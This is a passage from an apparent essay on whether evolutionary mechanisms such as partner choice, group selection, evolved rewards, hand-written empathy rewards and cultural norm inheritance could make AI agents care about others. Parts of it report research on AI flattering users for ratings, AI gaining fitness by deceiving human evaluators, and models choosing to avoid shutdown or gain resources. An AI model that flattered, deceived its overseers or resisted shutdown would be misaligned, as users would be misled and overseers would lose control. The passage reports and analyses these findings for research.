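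An assistant gives up reward when it tells a user something unwelcome and gets a lower rating for it. Training on ratings discourages this unless raters value candour, as the annotators in Community Alignment sometimes seemed to. When users switch products or developers retire models, helpful models can become more common, but this does not reinforce any behaviour within a model.

Partner choice could select for real care if choosers knew their partners long enough to notice pretence. Users who rate a single reply have little chance to do so. Lo and Zhao define alignment by a system's behaviour, not its motives. Researchers could check whether a model is equally candid when told that nobody will rate its answer. Cleaner fish would fail a similar test, because they bite more when no other client is watching.

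*Human beneficiaries.* Because people do the choosing, partner choice steers help to them more directly than kin selection or reciprocity among AI agents does. But it favours only the people who choose, and only by their own judgement at the time. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the other person in the quarrel had no say, and the sycophantic model was less likely to mention them. A user with no alternative assistant cannot switch, like a client fish with only one cleaning station.

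If people stop distinguishing between helpful and unhelpful systems, the mix of models in use can shift toward unhelpful ones even if no model's weights change. Lo and Zhao calculate that if helping takes 5% of a lineage's resources and failures are rare, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative to one that never helps then falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 cycles.

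## Group selection and rewards evolved for whole groups

People who choose between AI assistants select whole systems. Biologists have long argued over whether natural selection also acts on whole groups of animals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism and Group Selection* traces the idea to Charles Darwin, who suggested in 1871 that a tribe with many courageous, sympathetic and faithful members would defeat a tribe with few. But he also saw that, within a tribe, the brave often die young and leave fewer children than the selfish.

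Many biologists later took it for granted that the good of the group would prevail, a view that John Maynard Smith and George Williams attacked in the 1960s. They objected that free-riders in an altruistic group receive help without giving any, so they outbreed the altruists around them. Richard Dawkins later called this "subversion from within".

### How altruists can lose in every group and still spread

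Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20. Each animal leaves 10 offspring, plus 5 times the share of altruists in its group, minus 1 if it is an altruist itself. Each altruist thus gives up one offspring and adds five across its group.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Offspring per altruist | 13 | 10 | 12.4 |
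| Offspring per non-altruist | 14 | 11 | 11.6 |
| Altruists among the offspring | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |

The altruists' share falls within each group but rises in the whole population, because group 1 leaves 1,320 offspring and group 2 only 1,080.

Price's equation separates these two effects. If offspring resemble their parents, the change in the share of altruists is:

Cov(group's average fitness, group's share of altruists) + average over groups of Cov(individual's fitness, altruism)

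Fitness here is relative to the population's average of 12 offspring. Group 1 has an average fitness of 1.1 and a share of altruists 0.3 above the mean, while group 2 has an average fitness of 0.9 and a share 0.3 below the mean. The between-group part of the change in the altruists' share is therefore 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. Within each group, an altruist's fitness is 1/12 lower than a non-altruist's, so the within-group part is −1/12 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.013. In total, the altruists' share rises by 1.7 percentage points.

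The gain doesn't last if the groups stay separate. Group 1 grows to make up most of the population but keeps losing altruists. The altruists' overall share peaks at about 59% after eight generations and then falls towards zero. Altruism can persist only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups.

In the model of Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, groups do this by splitting. Offspring join their parent's group, and a group that reaches a maximum size n may divide in two and replace another group, which keeps the number of groups at m. Groups with more cooperators grow faster and so split more often. If selection is weak and splitting is rare, cooperation is favoured when

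b/c > 1 + n/m

With b = 3 and c = 1, n must be less than 2m, so 20 groups can sustain cooperation only if each has fewer than 40 members. Small groups help because chance makes them differ more from one another. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists similar conditions for effective group selection: small groups, few migrants, close relatedness within groups, and the extinction of whole groups. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature.

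### Whether group selection is kin selection in other terms

Traulsen and Nowak's condition can be rearranged as rb > c, with r = m/(m + n). That is Hamilton's rule, which suggests that group selection and kin selection may describe the same process.

In the two-group example, the average altruist lives in a group that is 68% altruists, and the average non-altruist in one that is 32% altruists. The difference, 0.36, is a measure of relatedness, even though the animals in the example need not be family. Altruists therefore gain 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 offspring from having more altruists in their groups and lose 1 by helping. Their net advantage is 0.8, the gap between 12.4 and 11.6 in the table. Kin selection theory and group selection theory give the same total change, but the first divides it into the cost to the helper and the benefit from similar neighbours, and the second into a within-group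 part and a between-group part.

*Price's equation made clear* concludes from this equivalence that biologists spent decades in a fierce debate largely over nothing. In *Social semantics* (2008), West, Griffin and Gardner argued that the choice of approach still matters in practice. They find kin selection models easier to build and apply to particular species, and they think talk of group selection has mostly caused confusion.

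Other biologists reject the equivalence, or the usefulness of kin selection theory. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson questioned the value of inclusive fitness, Hamilton's method of counting relatives' offspring. Wilson had once been among its main proponents. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, says that 137 scientists signed one of the replies criticizing their paper. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, accused the critics of dubious mathematics. van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues that some group selection is not kin selection and that Hamilton's rule sometimes gets the direction of selection wrong. Wild and West (2026), however, in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, attribute the supposed failures of inclusive fitness to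 misunderstanding.

Part of the disagreement is about what an equation can show. Martins and Nomura (2026), in *Beyond formal equivalence*, reviewed 94 studies and argue that two models can be translatable into each other without giving the same causal explanation. Suppose good diggers leave 12 offspring and poor diggers 10, whoever their neighbours are. With 80 good diggers in one group and 20 in the other, the between-group part of Price's equation is 1.6 points, even though living in a group has made no difference to anyone. A positive between-group part therefore isn't enough to show that selection acted on groups.

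This ambiguity matters less for AI training, because the developer writes the procedure for choosing which agents or behaviours to keep. We can check whether that procedure compares individuals or groups.

### Groups of identical copies

Suppose group 1 consists of 100 copies of an altruistic network and group 2 of 100 copies of a selfish one. Every member of group 1 now leaves 14 offspring and every member of group 2 leaves 10. The within-group part is zero because members of the same group don't differ in the trait, so it can't covary with their number of offspring. The altruists' share rises from 50% to 58% in one generation and keeps rising towards 100%. Gardner (2015), in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection*, argues that groups will look designed for their own success only if something nearly abolishes selection within them, and he names two things that can do so, clonality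 and the repression of competition.

Copies of a model usually learn to defect if each learns from its own reward, even though they are perfect clones. This happens because the policy gradient selects among actions, and two copies can act differently in the same game.

The policy gradient is also a covariance, so it divides in the same way. Suppose many pairs of copies play the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, and each copy cooperates half the time. Pairs in which both cooperate average 2 per player, mixed pairs average 1, and pairs in which both defect get 0. Pairs that cooperate more therefore earn more, which contributes +0.25 to the gradient. But in each mixed pair the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1, which contributes −0.5, for a total of −0.25.

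If the developer instead gives both copies the pair's average reward, the −0.5 disappears and the +0.25 remains. A team reward thus represses competition within the group.

### Selecting teams and discarding models

Developers can also select between whole teams. They could train twenty teams, score each as a unit, and copy the members of the best ten. In the two-group example, a developer who kept only the highest-scoring individuals would keep the 20 non-altruists in group 1, who score 14 each, while one who kept the highest-scoring group would also keep the 80 altruists they benefited from.

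In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade tested group selection in flour beetles. He bred them under several regimes, selecting between whole groups in one, between individuals in another and at random in a third. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, selection between groups produced an evolutionary response beyond that of the other processes.

When teams compete, one team's gain may be the other's loss. Suppose two teams of five play for a prize worth 4 to each member of the winning team, and an agent can give up 1 to raise its team's chance of winning by 20 percentage points. The agent expects to lose 0.2, so its own reward discourages the sacrifice. Its team gains 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3 on average, so selection between teams favours the sacrifice. The opposing team expects to lose 4, so the two teams together are worse off by 1, even though the agent behaved altruistically towards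 its own team. Loyalty within Darwin's tribes likewise helped them to conquer their neighbours.

A company that keeps one model and drops another also selects between groups of identical copies. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models where this could lead if AI systems designed their own successors while people decided how much computing power each lineage received. This computing power serves as fitness. Because each program leads to new programs unlike itself, fitness need not rise over time and can even fall to zero. It converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of near-copies of itself.

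Whether people would like the result depends on what they reward. Harris shows that selection favours both ability and deception if deceiving human evaluators adds to a system's fitness on top of its real ability. He suggests allocating resources by purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, which would remove the advantage of fooling a judge. But a score on such a task does not measure how a system treats people, so rewarding that score would not favour kindness, and would select against kindness if being kind used up resources. Harris's model also leaves out communication between AI systems, and so any cooperation that depends on it.

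### Letting evolution write the reward

Selecting teams changes which agents survive. Evolution also shaped what animals find rewarding, such as the company of their young, and each animal learns how to behave from those rewards. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018), Wang, Hughes and colleagues built a version of this two-level process at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

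Groups of five agents, drawn from a population of 50, played either the river-cleaning game Clean Up or Harvest, which poses the same dilemma as Commons Harvest. Each agent learned by policy gradient from the game's own reward for collecting apples plus an intrinsic reward. A very small neural network, the reward network, calculated the intrinsic reward from a running record of what every player had recently earned. It could raise or lower an agent's reward when others did well.

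The reward networks changed by a slower process than gradient descent, in which the program copied successful networks with small random changes and dropped unsuccessful ones. Success meant apples collected minus fines, which players could impose on one another. The intrinsic reward didn't count, so a network could not succeed just by giving its player high rewards.

Wang and colleagues varied who had a reward network, how they measured its success and how they chose the players for each game. In assortative matching, the program ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. It measured cooperativeness in Clean Up by the time an agent had spent cleaning, and in Harvest by how far the agent's earnings had fallen below the group's average.

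| Reward network | Scored on | Players matched | Group's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | At random | About 0 in Clean Up, 400 in Harvest |
| None | – | By cooperativeness | No better |
| One per agent | Agent's own earnings | At random | No better in Clean Up, moderately better in Harvest |
| One per agent | Agent's own earnings | By cooperativeness | High in both |
| One for all five players | Group's total earnings | At random | About as high |

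The third row shows subversion from within. A reward network that made its agent enjoy cleaning would leave that agent with fewer apples and the four other players with more, so their reward networks would score better. Under random matching, generous agents were no more likely than selfish ones to be grouped with other generous agents, so the reward networks evolved to be selfish.

Assortative matching grouped generous agents together, which is another way to produce high relatedness. It required a reliable record of each agent's cooperativeness, which the researchers could calculate from the game but which agents outside a simulation may not have. It also had no effect without the reward networks, so grouping generous agents together wasn't enough for them to learn to clean.

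In the last row, the program picked one reward network for each game and gave it to all five players. Because the players shared the network, within-group selection on it was zero, and it spread only if groups that used it did well. This gives the benefit of clonality without identical agents, since each player still had its own policy network, the part that chooses actions. The policy networks still competed for individual earnings.

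Wang and colleagues point out that this differs from standard group selection, because the policy networks kept moving from one reward network to another. They suggest that a shared reward network may be closer to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well, regardless of how individual members fare.

The reward networks had only two hidden units, so Wang and colleagues could inspect what had evolved. In Clean Up, one unit dropped out almost completely, which they take to mean that it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two units had large weights of opposite sign. The researchers suggest that agents there needed a more complicated rule that could also respond to others taking too much. A variant that used the rewards players expected rather than those they had recently received did worse and was less stable, probably because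 the agents first had to learn to predict rewards accurately.

The results come from two simulated games in which every agent's reward network received exact information about the other players' rewards, but no equally exact measure of human welfare exists.

### Evolved rewards since 2018

Later work has taken up parts of this design. Rosseau and colleagues gave agents artificial genes and had them value one another's payoffs according to genetic similarity, but kept the genes fixed in their experiments. They outline an extension in which populations evolve in a space with limited resources, and hypothesise that it would produce an arms race in which each new strategy is a gradual improvement on what other agents had learned. They have not shown that this would favour helping. It may reward better ways of exploiting dissimilar agents as readily as better ways of helping similar ones.

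A language model could also propose reward functions as program code, and selection could keep the ones that work. Unlike random mutation, the model might draw on ideas about fairness from human text. But if each agent's proposed reward function were scored on that agent's own earnings, Wang and colleagues' third row suggests that the selfish ones would win, however fair the first proposals were. Using code would also let a person read the reward function and check whose welfare it counts.

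### Whom an evolved reward serves

Selection between groups favors helping others at a disadvantage to oneself when it is stronger than selection within groups. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, agents earned no apples for cleaning the river, but the evolved reward gave them an incentive to do it.

This process also comes closer to instilling a motive than a plain team reward does, because it produced a separate signal inside the training process that rises when others do well. The signal is still not the same as caring, since an agent might learn only to clean whenever the river is dirty, which its policy network could do without representing anyone's welfare. But Wang and colleagues' agents received their latest intrinsic reward as an input, so they had information about how others were faring during play. To test whether an agent used that information, researchers could fix the weights,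 make apples worthless to the other four players and see whether the agent cleaned less or, out of habit, cleaned as much as before.

An evolved reward may last longer than a cooperative habit. Training on an agent's own earnings tends to erode such habits, but an agent that keeps its intrinsic reward could go on learning and still find it worthwhile to help. The pressure towards selfishness would return, however, if developers dropped the reward network after training or began to score it on individual earnings.

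Group selection favours behaviour that benefits the group being scored. Suppose five agents and five villagers fish the same pond, and one agent can block a stream so that the agents catch 4 more fish and the villagers 6 fewer. A reward network scored on the agents' total catch will evolve to encourage blocking the stream, and the more the agents care about one another, the more willing each will be to block it. If the score also includes the villagers' catch, blocking the stream lowers it by 2, and the network will evolve to discourage it.

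## Hand-written rewards for other agents' welfare

Wang and colleagues used an evolutionary process to find a reward that made agents clean the river for one another. A developer can also write such a reward directly. Early examples used small networks in simulated games, and more recent ones are intended for language models.

### Guilt and envy

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that many people dislike unequal outcomes, whether they come out behind or ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this idea into a reward for learning agents. In a group of N players, player i receives:

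r_i − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0)

Here r_i is the player's own reward from the game, and each sum runs over the other players j. The first sum measures how far others are ahead, and α sets how much the player minds this, which amounts to envy. The second measures how far others are behind, and β sets the strength of what we might call guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, a defector who meets a cooperator finishes 4 ahead, so guilt lowers its payoff from 3 to 3 − 4β. Two cooperators get 2 each, so a player does better by cooperating with a cooperator if β is above 1/4. It still does better by defecting against a defector, because guilt applies only to a player who is ahead.

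Hughes and colleagues' agents played longer games, in which players collect rewards at different times. The researchers therefore compared running totals of each agent's rewards, with older rewards counting for less, and let every agent see the totals. A small β can then have a larger effect, because each reward is counted over many steps. Suppose the totals fade by 5% a step, and an agent already ahead of everyone picks another apple, worth 1. With β = 0.05, the apple adds 0.05 of guilt at first and slightly less on each later step. The guilt adds up to 1, which cancels the apple's value.

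Groups of five played Clean Up and Harvest, where players could also give up 1 unit of reward to fine another player 50. Without the extra terms, agents failed at both games. In Clean Up, envy did not help, but five guilty agents learned to cooperate, with two of them regularly cleaning the river. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing, because it fined players who took too many. The fines wasted much of the group's reward.

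In a separate test, guilty agents often pressed a button that sent their own uneaten apples to another player, which agents without the extra terms did not do. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained no apples by doing so. The formula therefore rewards equality rather than concern for others' welfare. Guilt gives an agent no reason to help someone who is already better off, and envy can reward harming them.

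### A target for others' share

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for how people prefer to divide benefits between themselves and others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) distinguishes competitive people, who maximise their lead over others, from prosocial people, who maximise the total, and altruistic people, who maximise what others get. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed such preferences as an angle:

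θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

training reward = own reward − w × |target angle − θ|

A selfish agent has a target angle of 0°, a prosocial one 45° and an altruistic one 90°. The weight w sets how much the target matters. An agent that earns a reward of 1 while the others average 1 is at 45°. If the others average 3, it is at about 72°.

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The table gives each group's total reward and, in brackets, a measure of equality that is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent earns everything.

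| Agents' target angles | HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, averaging 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Populations made up only of altruists earned high total rewards, but individual rewards were very unequal. An agent with a target of 90° does best on the angle term by earning nothing while others earn something, which not all agents can do at once. Most agents worked for the group, and a few specialised in collecting the apples. Varied populations avoided this split. The comparison somewhat favours the altruists, because the researchers had chosen the value of w that worked best for altruists.

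Unlike the weight on others' rewards used in reward sharing, the angle depends only on the proportions between rewards. A group is at 45° whether everyone earns 1 or everyone earns 100. An agent with a 45° target therefore gets no extra reward for raising everyone's rewards equally, which may help explain why such agents earned almost nothing in Clean Up.

### Sharing another agent's need

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, began from an agent's bodily needs. Each agent has an energy level and a "drive", a number that rises as the energy level moves away from its ideal value. The agent's reward is the fall in its drive. To couple two agents, the researchers added half of the partner's drive:

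D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner

In the simplest game, one agent controls the food and the other can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high, with a drive of 0.05, or low, with a drive of 3.00. On each step, the agent with the food either eats it, which makes its own energy high, or passes it, which makes its partner's energy high. If it passes, its own energy has a 10% chance of dropping from high to low.

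Suppose the agent's own energy is high and its partner's is low. Counting only the next step, passing the food loses the agent an average of 0.1 × 2.95 ≈ 0.29 and lowers the partner's drive by 2.95. An uncoupled agent gains nothing from the drop in its partner's drive, so it eats. A coupled agent gains half of 2.95, about 1.47, so it passes the food. If both agents' energy is low, the coupled agent gains 2.95 from eating and 1.47 from passing, so it eats first.

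Yoshida and Man compared agents that could see their partner's energy, agents whose drive included their partner's, agents with both features and agents with neither. Seeing the partner's energy alone did not lead agents to help. Agents whose drive included their partner's did help, but those that couldn't see the partner's energy handed over food indiscriminately. Agents with both features passed food more often when their partner was low on energy. The pattern was the same when agents had to carry food to their partners.

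This result is relevant to pretraining, which teaches a model a lot about what people need. In these games, knowing what another agent needed changed an agent's behavior only when its own reward depended on the other agent's state.

### Kindness rewards for language models

Hewson (2024), in *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, proposes giving language models an intrinsic reward for kindness, which he defines as the motivation to maximise another individual's reward. Since nobody knows a user's reward function, he assumes that it matches the model's own. Training would proceed as follows:

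1. The model replies to a message.
2. The model writes the next message on the other person's behalf.
3. A program swaps the names, so that the person's message appears to be the model's.
4. The program calculates the reward the model would have received for that message and uses it to train the model.

Hewson does not report an experiment, and the proposal has a weakness. Much of the model's reward would come from the reward model used in preference training. If that reward model scored a person's message, it would measure whether the person wrote like a good assistant. A despairing message might score badly because it was unhelpful, and a polite one might score well however its author felt.

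Other researchers use simulated users. In *RLVER* (2025), a simulated user updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the language model's reward reflects the final score. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) samples several replies to the same message, scores the simulated user's next emotion as +1, 0 or −1, and rewards each reply relative to the others. If four replies lead to scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, training reinforces the first and discourages the last. If all four lead to a score of 1, training reinforces none of them.

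Developers can also train models on moral principles. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tunes GPT-4o on the moves that a formula recommends in a prisoner's dilemma, using one version of the formula for a selfish player and another for a moral player. Economists model the moral player as someone who gives weight k to the payoff they would get if everyone acted as they do. In the one-shot game with simultaneous moves, this player cooperates when kb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with k in place of relatedness.

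*MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reason as a utilitarian, who counts everyone's welfare equally. The model's agreement with utilitarianism rose from 0.21 to 0.96 on dilemmas outside the training distribution. But a model gives up nothing by recommending a sacrifice in a hypothetical dilemma, so the score is weak evidence of whether it would help others at a loss to itself.

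### Exploitation by selfish partners

A selfish partner can exploit an agent that gives its partner's reward the same weight as its own. Greedy agents did this to models that Piche and colleagues had trained on the sum of both players' rewards. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged language models to cooperate but could also make them easier for selfish agents to exploit.

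Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable", but their evidence is indirect. Guilt resolved the dilemma only when guilty agents made up a large share of the group.

Adding envy makes agents punish free-riders, but the fines reduce the agents' rewards. Another remedy for free-riding is to make the weight on a partner's reward depend on how the partner behaves. The Bayesian Reciprocator does this, but it values only partners it believes are like itself.

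How much exploitation matters also depends on who benefits. If a person gets more from an assistant than they give back, the assistant is doing its job. It is more serious when someone uses a kind assistant to harm others. Hewson acknowledges that his reward counts only the welfare of the person in the conversation, who may ask for something that harms a third party. Including third parties' welfare in the reward would address this, but the developer would have to estimate that too.

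### Working out what another person wants

A game's program knows every player's reward, so a developer can simply add it to another player's. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, try to infer rewards from behaviour instead. They assume that agent i maximises

r_i + λ/(n − 1) × (sum of the other agents' rewards)

in a group of n agents. The altruism level λ is 0 for a selfish agent, 1 for an agent that values the others' average reward as much as its own, and negative for a spiteful one.

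The same behaviour can fit several combinations of λ and r. A chef who keeps passing onions to a colleague may like passing onions, or may care about a colleague who likes to cook. Pairing the chef with a colleague who gets nothing from cooking would distinguish the two explanations, because a chef motivated by care would stop. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two sufficiently different groups is enough to determine its λ exactly, if the agents behave as the model assumes.

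They tested this on randomly generated three-player games, measuring error on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Their best method had an error of 0.024 in estimating altruism when given data on agents in four groups, and 0.352 when given data on only one group. In a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs, they inferred each chef's rewards and replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they could set. The remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner given the chef's true rewards.

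A rival method misjudged the chef's rewards, so when the researchers made its AI partner more altruistic, the chef did no better and sometimes did worse.

The method assumes that agents know one another's rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others. Reciprocators violate the second assumption because they are generous only to some partners. Unlike the simulated chefs, people often behave this way.

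In a longer version of their study, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025), Yoshida and Man had each agent display an outward expression of its internal state. An agent learned to estimate its own energy level from its own expression, then applied the same rule to its partner's. In the game where one agent carried food to the other, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps when the first agent was coupled and received this estimate, about 1,200 when the rule was untrained, and about 340 without coupling.

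The rule worked for the partner because the researchers had designed both agents to express their states in the same way. A language model can't assume that a person's words relate to the person's needs in the same way that its own words relate to anything inside it. Hewson assumes that the user's reward matches the model's, and he acknowledges that this assumption has the same flaw.

A reward based on a simulated user's emotions could also teach flattery, because a realistic simulated user would presumably rate flattery highly, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did.

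People can't observe one another's welfare directly either, and they manage to be kind by asking, watching what happens and correcting their mistakes. A model could do this too, but the reward would have to make asking worthwhile, for example by scoring how the person was doing weeks later.

### Whether the agent comes to want what the reward describes

Hewson argues that training on people's approval may produce a model that is motivated to appear kind. The same objection applies to his own reward, which a model could earn without caring about anyone.

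Help that varies with the recipient's need is better evidence. Yoshida and Man's agents with both coupling and a view of the partner gave such help, but the simplest game offered only two actions and one need, and a very simple rule could produce the same behaviour.

Coupling also leaves open whether an agent aims to help its partner or only to lower its own drive. If the agent estimates its partner's energy from the partner's expression, anything that makes the partner look contented will lower the agent's drive as much as feeding the partner would. An experimenter could test the agent's aim by letting it look away or by painting a contented expression on its partner. An agent that wanted its partner to be well fed would still bring food.

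Another reply is to guarantee conduct without relying on motives. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) responds to the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have "maternal instincts" towards people. Balogh first proves that care has to come from outside a learner's own objective. If a learner's reward and observations don't depend on what happens to a recipient, it learns exactly the same behaviour when someone relabels harmful outcomes as harmless.

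Balogh's learner can bring water to thirsty people or work on its own task. Giving others' welfare a weight in its reward is not enough to protect them, since a large enough reward for the task will outweigh it. Balogh shows that a fixed penalty for neglect works only if the value the learner places on its own choices has an upper limit, so he uses a veto instead. A separate network learns how acceptable each action is for the recipient, on a fixed scale of harm that the learner's own reward can't alter. The learner may choose only among actions that score at least 1/2, or among the best available if none does.

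Networks with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. The water world has only 27 kinds of situation, and the network receives a ready-made description of each. The veto also doesn't change the agent's preferences. An agent that would rather finish its task brings water because the veto has removed the alternative. Balogh has no general result on whether such an agent would choose to keep the veto.

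### Hand-written rewards and the four tests

Hand-written rewards reinforce costly help more directly than any evolutionary analogue, because the developer decides how much another agent's gain counts. A guilt term, which penalizes an agent for having more than others, reinforces such help only while the helper is ahead.

The evidence for a motive is weak. The best evidence comes from agents that adjusted their help to a partner's need, but they may only have been lowering their own drive.

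A developer can write a reward specifically for people's welfare, whereas kin selection and reciprocity among AI agents do not single out people as beneficiaries. But the game experiments included only artificial agents, and the emotional rewards for language models came from simulated users. The reward covers the welfare of people outside the conversation only if the developer adds it.

If the developer drops the written reward, further training on the agent's own reward could erode the disposition, as it could with an evolved reward. To prevent this, Balogh checks every proposed update and rejects any that would change the required judgements about harm, which is possible when someone can list those judgements in advance.

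## Human text as a carrier of norms shaped by cultural group selection

A developer who writes a reward for kindness has to decide whose welfare counts and how to measure it. Over thousands of years, human societies have answered these questions with norms about sharing, fairness and the treatment of strangers. Much of the text that language models learn from describes, teaches or disputes those norms, so a model might pick them up without anyone writing a reward. One theory of how such norms arise extends group selection from genes to culture.

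### How norms spread between groups

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson developed the theory of cultural group selection from the 1980s on, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich has extended it. Neighbouring groups differ little in their genes because people marry between them. Norms mix less easily, since newcomers and their children tend to learn the local ones.

Suppose that 80% of one group and 20% of another share their food, and that a tenth of each group swaps places. The shares become 74% and 26%. If people then copy the majority more often than its size alone would lead them to, the groups move apart again. In Boyd and Richerson's model of conformity, a share p becomes

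p + D × p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D is the strength of conformity. With D = 0.5, the groups return to about 79% and 21%.

Punishment also keeps groups different. Someone who gains 1 by keeping his food but loses 2 when his neighbours shun him is better off sharing. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any norm, even a useless or harmful one. Neighbouring groups can therefore settle on different norms, and groups whose norms serve them better may conquer others, attract migrants or be imitated.

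The more groups differ, the greater the sacrifice their norms can require. The share of variation that lies between groups serves as relatedness in Hamilton's rule, so helping spreads when this share exceeds c/b. In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries and estimated that share at about 8% for values and beliefs and about 0.5% for genes. At those values, a norm of helping can spread if b is more than 12.5 times c, whereas a gene for helping needs b to be more than 200 times c.

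The expansion of the Nuer, in what is now South Sudan, is a well-documented case of cultural group selection. The Nuer and the neighbouring Dinka both herded cattle, lived in similar country and had similar weapons. Between about 1820 and 1890, the Nuer roughly quadrupled their territory, mostly by taking Dinka land. In 1985 the anthropologist Raymond Kelly attributed this largely to Nuer customs. Marriage payments required many cattle, which gave men a reason to raid, and the kinship system let them gather larger war parties. Many captured or displaced Dinka became Nuer and adopted their customs.

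Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker object that cultural group selection resembles natural selection only loosely. People devise norms on purpose, and others adopt them for reasons or under pressure, so ordinary psychology may explain their spread. Spread by conquest is also slow. Joseph Soltis, Boyd and Richerson estimated in 1995 that a norm would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way, based on the rates at which groups in New Guinea had died out. Imitation is faster, but it depends heavily on people's own judgement. If the critics are right, the reasons people gave for their norms, many of them preserved in text, matter more than competition between groups.

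### Pretraining as inheritance

Applied to AI, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Human text records norms that competition between groups helped to produce.
2. A model that learns to predict this text acquires those norms.
3. The model therefore receives the product of the selection without undergoing it.

The conclusion follows. A child born among the Nuer in 1900 learned Nuer customs without fighting in the wars that had spread them. The doubts are about which norms the text records and what a model acquires by predicting that text.

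Anthropic writes in the constitution for its Claude models that it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because of the role of human text in training. This is a weaker claim than saying that Claude inherits human norms, since someone can have the concept of fairness and still cheat.

### What the text records

Norms that spread by conquest tend to include norms that favour conquest, and the loyalty of Nuer raiders to one another did not benefit the Dinka they raided. Human writing therefore includes slave codes, war propaganda and defences of caste, as well as arguments against them. It is also a poor sample of how people behave, since they write more about crimes than about ordinary courtesy and often endorse norms that they break.

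A model that predicts human text well must continue a slaveholder's diary as a slaveholder would and an abolitionist's pamphlet as an abolitionist would. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) uses "persona" to mean the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's documents. On this view, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, and later training builds the assistant from parts of them. The model would then learn both kind and cruel dispositions from human text, and its conduct would depend on which persona it was simulating.

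If a model plays the role of an AI, writing about AI becomes important, and much of that writing describes machines that deceive people or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the influence of writing about AI by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models on different versions of a 500-billion-token collection of web text. One version left out most of the discussion of AI. Two others kept it and added documents, about 1% of the training text, about AI systems in tempting situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one set of added documents and well in the other.

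The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. The bad action would help an AI avoid shutdown, gain resources or pursue some other aim of its own. The added documents covered the same situations as the scenarios drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote no documents for the scenarios drawn from a textbook.

| Pretraining text | Bad action chosen, article scenarios | Bad action chosen, textbook scenarios |
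|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

What a model reads about AI systems can therefore change how it behaves when it acts as one. But the helpful documents in this experiment were written to order by other language models. Comparing the top two rows shows that the text people had written of their own accord made the models' choices worse. This counts against the claim that human text passes on good norms by default, at least where the norms concern AI.

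### Knowing a norm and following it

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, showed how large the gap can be between a language model knowing a norm and following it. They invented a world in which a dispatcher assigns trading runs to crews. The dispatcher can choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which ignores price and gives each run to the qualified crew that has had the fewest runs that year.

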